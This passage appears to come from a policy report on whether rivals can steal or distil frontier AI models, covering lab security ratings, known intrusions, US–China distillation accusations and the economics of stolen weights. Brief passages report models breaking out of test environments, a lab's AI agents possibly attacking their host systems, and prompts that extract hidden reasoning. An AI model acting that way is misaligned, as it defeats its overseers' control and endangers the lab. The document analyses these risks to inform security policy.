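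The tables leave out one effect of theft that would strengthen the case against racing. A country that holds back alone always scores 0, as if the racer were sure to dominate it. But if models are easy to steal, the country that held back can steal the racer's. If that raises its score above 1, holding back becomes its best response even to a rival that is certain to race. This requires the country to have good spies and enough chips, and the racer to have poor security.

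Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what. They think this case is unrealistic because no country is certain to race, and one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow. They also acknowledge that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival. In that case, a mutual race would score below 0, and a country should hold back even if it expects the other to race.

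*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by Dung, replaces the fixed scores with variables. It models two countries that can either race to superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. The value of winning runs from 0, where the winner has no advantage, to 1, where it takes everything. The lower this value is, the less harm the countries need to expect from uncontrolled AI for a mutual pause to be stable. This supports the view that theft weakens the case for racing. But in the model, the countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and theft brings them level. The model does not include theft as a variable, so it does not show which effect is larger.

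Roussel and colleagues also find that, under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the country behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. A country that followed Harjas's advice could end up pausing while its rival races.

### Where critics disagree

People who want AI mainly for its products, for science or for repairing their own defences reject the premise that AI benefits them only if their rivals lack it. For example, a new medicine still works if a rival also has the model that found it.

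Some people reject the claim that a rival can steal the models because they expect labs to become secure in time. Aschenbrenner agrees that this is possible, but thinks only a government-backed effort would secure the labs against China's best spies.

Critics who stress the importance of chips and engineering skill deny that stealing a model transfers most of the advantage, as do those who expect the leader to stay ahead by moving faster than the thief. Aschenbrenner answers that matching the leader's models might be enough for China to win if it has more computing capacity and is less cautious.

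One objection is that the leader would use a new capability within days, before the model is stolen. This is most plausible for a single operation the leader has prepared in advance, and least plausible for safety research, which may need every month of the lead.

A critic could also accept all four premises but argue that racing doesn't arm China, since China would soon have built the same thing itself. That would mean the lead was short to begin with.

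## How well leading labs can protect their models and methods

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American labs, probably could not keep their models from a determined foreign intelligence service. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated both labs at or just below SL3, the level that should stop cybercrime syndicates. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who worked on the National Security Council and has since examined both labs' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

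Anthropic disputes the rating. It says RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, and an outside reviewer could miss undisclosed defences as well as weaknesses. News outlets also differ slightly on the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) places the two labs at or just below level 3, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) places both below it.

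Faisal reports that Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The company described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who exploit previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Companies seldom volunteer such weaknesses, so the admission is good evidence about Anthropic's own security. Anthropic added that no other frontier developer meets the standard either, but this is weaker evidence because it cannot inspect its competitors' defences.

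A lab at SL3 is exposed to rare, top-priority operations, and may also be vulnerable to the SL4-type attacks that a top cyber power can mount more than a hundred times a year. Even ten failed attacks, at up to $10 million each, would cost less than developing a leading model from scratch.

If each attempt at theft has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. The formula treats the attempts as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances, because a defence that stops one team may well stop the next and a failed attempt can put the lab on alert.

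### From level 3 to level 5

When RAND published its scale of security levels in 2024, its first recommendations were mostly basic precautions that a company can take by itself: keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and setting up a programme to catch insider threats. Reaching the higher levels would change how a lab works from day to day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures for protecting algorithmic secrets that show how large the change would be.

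| Area | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | A programme to detect insider threats | Vetting to government standards, with limits on researchers' travel and communication |
| Information | Formal classification of data | Much stricter limits on who knows what |
| Networks and buildings | Networks divided into segments | Isolated facilities, shielded so that equipment does not leak signals |
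| Suppliers | Checks on the supply chain | A supply chain split up so that each part knows little about the rest |

They think labs can probably start on level 3 now while still operating much like ordinary companies. Some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help.

A lab can't protect its weights just by encrypting the file, because the chips have to read the weights whenever the model runs. One remedy is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a chip is working on it. Another is a tamper-resistant module that would hold the weights, but engineers still have to design it. Gekker and colleagues rank both among the ten most important priorities in AI security.

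The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts who shaped that ranking instead gave first place to a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They apparently do not expect security measures alone to be enough. Some of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs and could profit from several of the recommendations, but deterrence is a job for governments. Deterrence is also limited, because a government can punish a theft only if it discovers the theft and identifies who was behind it.

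In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders. This did not commit them to stopping any particular kind of attacker. Anthropic went further in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard designed mainly to stop non-state attackers.

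In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and that the government should require it. She sees a mismatch between what the labs say about the risks and what they spend on security.

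### What intruders and insiders have reached

The best-documented recent intrusion is Hacktron's at OpenAI on 25 July 2026. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), three Hacktron researchers (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob) write that they reached the company's internal code less than 72 hours after their first discovery, through several employees' ChatGPT accounts. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) mentions only one employee's account, but does not dispute that the researchers reached the code.

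The researchers took care not to learn anything sensitive and stopped once they had proved their access. OpenAI confirmed a fix roughly 14 hours after their first report. The researchers believe they could also have reached other services that employees had connected to their accounts, such as email and Slack, but they do not describe entering them or claim to have reached any model weights.

Hacktron sells security services and benefits from the publicity, but OpenAI's fix and payment support its central claim. The incident shows that outsiders could reach a place where a lab keeps some of its methods. They did not try to get from there to the weights, so it is unknown whether they could have.

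The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

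The clearest insider case is Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 2,000 pages while secretly working with technology companies in China. The trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips, the networking equipment that connects them and the software that runs them in large clusters. They did not include model weights. Google discovered the main copying only around the end of 2023, about 19 months after it began.

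All three cases involved code, conversations or technical documents, so they are better evidence that rivals can take a lab's methods than that rivals can take its models.

### What the lack of a known theft shows

Bengio and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. A year later, Faisal still described the theft of the labs' most advanced models as a danger but gave no example.

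In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. That leak was public because anyone could download the files. But an intelligence agency that steals a model has good reason to keep the theft secret, since the developer might otherwise repair its defences or change its plans.

How much comfort the clean record should give depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a theft. Let h be the chance, judged before looking at the record, that a state has stolen a frontier model, and let d be the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. After a period with no news, the chance becomes:

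h × (1 − d) / (1 − h × d)

Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that a theft has happened, and no theft has become public. If nine in ten thefts would come out, the estimate should fall to about 9%. If only two in ten would, it should fall only to about 44%.

For a theft by a state, d is probably low, because the lab has to notice the intrusion and then somebody has to disclose it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI missed several signs that its own models were breaking out of their test environments. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion more than a year after it happened, and only from a newspaper. A lab that lost its weights would have stronger commercial reasons to stay silent, though a leak on that scale might be harder to hide from its own staff.

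The silence is better evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the file or demand a ransom for it.

The performance of Chinese models suggests that no Chinese lab has openly released a copy of a leading American model. Such a release would have abruptly closed the measured gap between the two countries' models, which estimates still put at several months. An agency could still be keeping a stolen model for its own hacking. A lab could also be discreetly using one to produce training data, because the resulting improvement would look much like ordinary progress.

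No theft of weights from the leading labs is on record, but that does not prove that their defences work. The assessments of those defences are the better guide to what a state could do if it tried.

### Why unreleased models are the best target

A lab's newest internal model is likely to be worth more to a thief than anything the lab sells. An outsider can pay to use a released model, and can copy some of its abilities by training on its outputs. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that US agencies accuse Chinese companies of this kind of copying. An outsider can't use an unreleased model or train on its outputs, so stealing it is the only quick way to get it.

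A model is worth more to a rival the earlier it is stolen. Suppose a rival is 7 months behind the leader's public models, and the leader uses each new model internally for 2 months before release. Stealing the model on release day would save the rival up to 7 months, while stealing it on the day training ends would save up to 9. The earlier theft would also give the rival the model before potential victims of an attack know that such a model exists. These figures are invented, but labs do hold models back, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos.

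If a lab uses an internal model to help build its successors, a thief who steals that model also gets some help with future research. If the lab withholds a system indefinitely because it is too dangerous or too useful to sell, a rival cannot get it by waiting for a public release.

An unreleased model is easier to protect in one respect, because fewer machines hold a copy before the lab sends it to the many data centres that serve customers. But researchers still need to test and modify it, and the more the lab relies on the model for everyday work, the more people and programs need access. A lab could limit access to its most capable systems, though this would slow its own work somewhat.

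Unpublished results present the same problem. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic intelligence, warned on 2 December that recent discoveries inside leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. According to Faisal, eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged organisations to adopt newer forms of encryption as soon as possible. The NSA says adversaries already store encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. A state that stole the discoveries and had the compute the method requires could start decrypting its stored messages at once. Replacing the encryption now would not protect messages the state had already collected.

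### Why secrets are harder to lock up than weights

A lab can confine its model weights to a few servers, but not its methods, which are spread across its code, documents, meetings and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways such secrets can leak, many of which don't involve breaking into computers. An employee can accidentally reveal one at a conference or in casual conversation, and a visitor can read one off a screen.

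The experts consulted rated human spying, and weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker on the scale, including amateurs. These ratings are judgments rather than measured success rates, but they fit the public record, in which a lone insider at Google and a lone hacker at OpenAI obtained technical information.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, in which each researcher learns only what their own work requires, so that one recruited employee or stolen laptop exposes only part of a method. At higher levels, fewer people know how the whole system fits together.

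A lab that limits what its teams can share in order to protect its secrets may discover less, because people find new methods partly by hearing about colleagues' problems in other teams. Protecting weights interferes less with research, since researchers can often run experiments on a model through a controlled interface without having a copy of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security at levels 4 and 5 to conflict with productivity more for secrets than for weights.

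Guarding a model's weights helps protect a lab's methods, because some of them can be worked out from the weights. But even if a lab guarded the weights extremely well, someone could still reveal a method in conversation. A capable state is therefore more likely to be able to steal a lab's methods than its models, and this would probably remain true even after a large investment in security.

### Whether AI that can hack favours the thief

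AI has changed the kind of attacker a lab faces. If a model can do much of the work of the specialists counted in RAND's scale, a small criminal group may be able to attempt what once took an intelligence agency's team. A lab that met SL3 in 2024 could then fall below it without weakening any of its defences. Hacktron's three researchers used Claude models in the work that gained them access to OpenAI.

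In AISI's latest tests, a Chinese model was only about four months behind a recent American one at hacking, so China's agencies do not need to steal an American model to get AI help with hacking.

Defenders have the same tools. A lab can use its strongest unreleased model to search its own software for flaws months before outsiders have anything as good. It can also read and change its private code, which outsiders normally can't. If labs use that time well, AI could remove many of the flaws that break-ins depend on.

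After a flaw is found, someone still has to write, test and install a repair, and labs rely on software from many other companies. An attacker may need only one flaw that nobody has fixed. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports on an open letter in which more than 100 signatories warned that hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled attacks. Their phrase "limited window" implies that defenders have only a little time left to prepare.

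A lab's own AI agents may also become an insider threat. They run on its computers, often with permission to read and change code, and a capable agent might attack the systems that host it. Gekker and colleagues list the study of such attacks among the ten most cost-effective priorities in the field. An outside hacker who took control of such an agent would start with whatever access the lab had given it.

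In the short run, AI models that can hack will probably help attackers more than labs, because an attacker can use a new flaw immediately, while a lab needs time to fix it. The advantage could shift to labs as they fix old flaws and write safer code. But better software security would do little to stop an employee who has learned a valuable method from taking it elsewhere.

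## Copying a model by using it

A lab whose weights are never stolen can still lose part of its lead through distillation, in which a rival buys access to the lab's model (the "teacher") and trains its own model (the "student") on the answers.

### What the copier collects and what it trains

In the simplest version, the copier writes a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It then trains its own model to give similar replies to the same prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The student has to be a competent language model already, so the copier must have paid for pre-training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts with good replies. He thinks finding the prompts is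 often the hardest part.

The intermediate steps that reasoning models write out are especially valuable for copying, because they show the student model how to reach an answer. Many US labs hide these steps from customers, but carefully worded prompts can still get a model to reveal them, according to *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

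According to CNAS, a teacher can also filter errors out of the copier's training data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, when the student practises on hard problems and earns rewards for solving them. Grading complex work, such as a whole program rewritten in another language, takes a strong model. Lambert doubts that grading helps much, because grades are messy and the best models cost too much to use this way. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and others of using a teacher for grading, but he considers the number of samples too small to have had a substantial effect.

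Distillation works best for abilities that show in a model's text, such as working step by step and making a start on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US labs are far ahead, where a copier could use a frontier model's answers to get its own model started. Distillation does less for skills that come from long practice in reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of a model's performance than it used to. It also does little for anything the copied model refuses to do. If that model's safeguards block requests for help with hacking, for example, the copier collects few examples of hacking.

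Lambert reports that open research projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

### How this differs from stealing the weights

Breaking into a lab and taking its weights is a crime, but the law on distillation is less settled. AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A company that trains on the output against the seller's terms has broken a contract. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent accounts may also amount to wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer, so any crime would lie mainly in how the copier gained access. US export rules don't help much, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently count paid access to a model as a controlled item.

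Someone who distils a model gets only a sample of its behaviour on the questions they thought to ask, while a thief gets the whole model, including abilities that its developer has blocked for customers.

The distiller also has to pay for pre-training and reinforcement learning, which the thief avoids. Both the distiller and the thief need chips to run the finished model, and these can be expensive. In Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, an analyst says that running K3 well takes racks of Nvidia chips that cost $4 million to $6 million per rack.

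### The accusations of 2026

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants the US government to act against them. In February, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each said that rivals had distilled their models. Lawfare reports that Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for the exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day.

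*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from another think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), combines the two disclosures. SCSP labels the counts as provider allegations that nobody has independently verified.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | 270–720 billion |
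| MiniMax | More than 13 million | 120–325 billion |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | 32–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion |

The last column extends Lambert's estimate, which CNAS cites, that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. His estimate didn't cover Alibaba, whose exchanges may have been longer or shorter.

CNAS compares these volumes with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 model, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens. It argues that even if the 16 million exchanges were split three ways, each company's share would exceed that "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company roughly 8 to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual split was very unequal. DeepSeek's share was smaller than R1's fine-tuning set, while Moonshot's was large enough to matter, at 5 to 13 times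 the size of that set.

Data on this scale is cheap. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). At that price, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million, a small fraction of the hundreds of millions needed to develop a leading system from scratch.

The White House took up the labs' complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) followed with an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six companies (DeepSeek,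 Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, a much stronger claim than that it helped.

Some details of the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek kept updating both models, so the list may include models used to train later versions. Even so, the newer models on the list cannot explain the performance of the original R1, which SCSP's chart places only about 3 points behind the US frontier. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so distilling it requires no deception.

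In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Their investigation included classified briefings and talks with AI developers, but it also drew on the September advisory. CNAS and SCSP both relied on Anthropic's counts. There are therefore fewer independent sources than reports, and all the figures for Claude come from Anthropic.

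The Chinese government rejects the charge. *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the commerce ministry calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, says that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acts against Chinese firms. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also dismissed the advisory.

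The two governments agree that distillation itself is legitimate. Kratsios has praised its role in making smaller, cheaper models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), but he objects to covert, large-scale distillation. The commerce ministry's reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which are the strongest part of the American case.

### How close Kimi K3 came

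Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) relied on rankings from the testing company Arena, which placed K3 ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of software that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 arrived in June.

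Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts concluded the gap between U.S. and Chinese AI had shrunk to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

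Moonshot AI itself wrote in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and had a "noticeable gap in user experience". Companies rarely understate their own products at launch, so this is good evidence that K3 had not matched those models.

SCSP gives Fable 5 a score of 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and K3 a score of 158. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the 5-point gap equals about 4 months of progress. CAISI, using a different method, measured a gap of 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

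K3 was much weaker at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best US models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten.

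K3's October successor was still 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

### How much of K3 distillation explains

Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record.

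Xian seems to have counted from Fable 5's return after a temporary withdrawal. The model was first released in June, and the US government then had it withdrawn after Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) places the withdrawal a month before K3's launch. Moonshot could have collected Fable's replies before the withdrawal, which would have given it at least a month to use them.

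A month is still too short to pre-train a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (another word for weights), so Fable's replies could have affected only the later stages of training. Lambert thinks they probably had no effect even there, because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is followed by long rounds of filtering and reinforcement learning. The three agencies state that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, and they may have intelligence that Lambert lacks. But their section on Moonshot gives no figure, and a lab can take a lot of data without gaining much from it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his own company's models, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

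Older Claude models are a more plausible source of help. Anthropic published its count of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in February, months before Fable 5 came out, so they all involved earlier models. Moonshot had plenty of time to use those replies. Yet K3 outperforms Opus 4.8, which is newer than every Claude model the agencies list as a source for Moonshot except Fable 5. Unless Moonshot gained a great deal from Fable 5 in a few weeks, much of the improvement must have come from its own training.

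Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into ability as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. It credits better training methods, two new designs for passing information through the network, and a system that uses only 16 of the model's 896 specialised parts, or "experts", at a time. Moonshot has an interest in saying so, but the figure is unremarkable. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months from 2012 to 2023, and at that rate a developer would gain a factor of about 2.8 in a year.

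The Decoder argues that K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation of distillation. The weakness is consistent with K3 having been trained on the outputs of a model that refused to demonstrate hacking. It is also consistent with a company putting its limited chips into coding and office work, which customers pay for. CNAS acknowledges that uneven test scores in Chinese models can generally come from distillation or from a developer's priorities.

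According to CNAS, properly measuring how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data.

### Anthropic's claim and the case for Chinese research

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a July statement from the company that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the US frontier but cannot make them equal or superior. He reasons that distillation needs much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese labs partly get around US chip restrictions. To overtake US labs, they would need to build more powerful models themselves, which he thinks they cannot do without American chips. Amodei uses the claim to argue for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation,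 both of which would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors.

Part of Amodei's argument follows from timing, since a copier has to wait for a model's release and then needs time to train on its answers. But a student model can surpass its teacher by learning from several models with different strengths, as the agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing, and then improving through reinforcement learning. Amodei's limit therefore depends more on the shortage of chips than on distillation.

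Lambert gives Chinese labs more credit. He says it takes a great deal of work to get from a first set of copied answers to a model as good as K3, and he expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. CNAS answers that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble over distillation if it didn't help them. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".

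These positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Distillation may be well worth $6 million to a company even if it saves only a few weeks. Moonshot needed good engineers to use Claude's answers, and they saved it some of the compute it would have needed to generate its own. K3's gap of about 4 months fits Amodei's claim, but a Chinese lab with fewer chips could have had the same gap after doing nearly everything itself.

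### Selling access, limiting it or keeping the model internal

Selling access earns the money that pays for the next model, and it also gives the copier its training data. The formula for the exclusive period therefore needs a third route. Let R be the number of months from the day the leader first has a capability until it sells access, and D the number of months a rival then needs to reproduce that capability with the help of distillation:

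exclusive period = min(L, T + A, R + D)

Suppose nobody steals the weights, so the middle term drops out, and a Chinese rival would need 8 months to match the capability on its own (L) or 5 months by distillation once access is on sale (D). If the leader starts selling after 1 month, it has the capability to itself for 6 months. If it waits 3 months, it has the full 8. Either way it sells without Chinese competition for 5 months, so waiting only delays the income. For an ability that distillation can't transfer, D is at least as long as L, and selling access doesn't shorten the time the leader has the ability to itself.

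The obstacle to delaying a release is usually another American lab. If a US competitor is only 2 months behind, a lab that waits 3 months loses its customers to that competitor, and the Chinese rival can distil the competitor's model instead.

Keeping a model internal removes the risk of distillation, though not of theft. This suits a lab that wants the model mainly to speed up its own research, since it can benefit from its lead without showing outsiders the model's outputs. But the lab gives up sales, and outside defenders can't use the model to repair their own software.

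A lab can limit access to customers whose identities it checks. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and the US government initially told OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. The House committees report that in September, five months after Mythos Preview, an American AI developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete software attacks at a comparable level. Zhipu may have reached that level through its own work or by distilling models other than Mythos Preview. The three agencies say it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold openly. The restriction on Mythos Preview still gave defenders about five months to prepare.

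A lab that sells widely can't identify many of its customers. When a business uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts or the replies with the model's developer. CNAS describes "transfer stations", resellers that give Chinese users access to blocked models and mix a copier's requests with ordinary ones. One of them, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal operating expenses. Copiers also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

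The agencies advise labs to watch for accounts with unusually heavy use, share warnings with one another and subtly alter their replies to suspected copiers. Altered replies would make the stolen data less useful, but a lab that suspected the wrong account would give a paying customer worse answers. Blocking suspected accounts and sharing warnings are safer, and would probably lengthen D somewhat.

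These measures protect a model only while its outputs are hard to get elsewhere. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so anyone with enough chips can now train another model on its outputs without opening an account with an American lab.

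## What a rival gains from stolen weights and methods

A rival that steals a model still has to pay to run it. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that running costs could grow so large that stealing the weights would save the rival only a small part of the total cost.

Developers can get better answers by training a model for longer or by letting it work for longer on each request, which uses more inference. Ord roughly estimates that increasing inference tenfold improves a model about as much as increasing pre-training fivefold. He imagines that training stops growing at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference behind each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which Ord says was falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improved. At that rate, a model like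 GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, would cost less than $20 million after one year and about $5 million after two.

The share of the total cost that a thief saves depends on how heavily the thief uses the model. Suppose a model cost $500 million to train. A thief who planned to spend $4.5 billion running it for customers around the world would save a tenth of the $5 billion total. A thief who planned to spend $5 million running it for a few hacking operations would save 99%. Ord limits his claim to thieves who want to use the model at roughly its developer's scale, and many would not.

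Even the developers' own spending does not yet match his description. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. A thief who served as many people as OpenAI does would therefore save up to half of the compute bill, but less in practice because some of that research goes towards later models.

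Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* examines how reasoning training improved scores on a set of hard maths problems. The training added 6 percentage points when the model used no more compute per question than before. It added another 28 when the model wrote out reasoning up to 30 times as long, which made each answer up to 30 times as expensive. So about 82% of the improvement came with higher running costs that a thief would also have to pay.

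Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a model may use more compute because it is doing a bigger job. Suppose a model could once do an hour's work for 2% of a person's wage and can now do a week's work at the same rate. It uses far more compute per task, but the work still costs no more relative to hiring someone. If most progress is like this, a thief with modest hardware can still get a lot of useful work out of a stolen model.

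Labs could also use the extra inference during training, which Ord treats separately. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to find better moves than its neural network would have picked on its own, and DeepMind then trained the network to pick those moves directly. Each round turned the compute used for searching into better weights. If labs improve frontier models mainly this way, more of their spending goes into the weights, and a rival saves more by stealing them.

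### China's shortage of chips

A Chinese thief would have far fewer chips than the American labs combined. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but this excludes smuggled chips.

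Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the time, and the five largest American developers together had about 6.1 million. A Chinese government that pooled every AI chip in the country could therefore roughly match one leading American lab, if it stopped everything else those chips were doing. Pooling is easier for running a model than for training one because, as Ord points out, inference can take place in many data centres. Chips that smugglers sell a few hundred at a time could run copies of a stolen model even if they were of little use for a large training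 run. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which US rules generally allow, but a state might hesitate to put a stolen model on a foreign company's machines.

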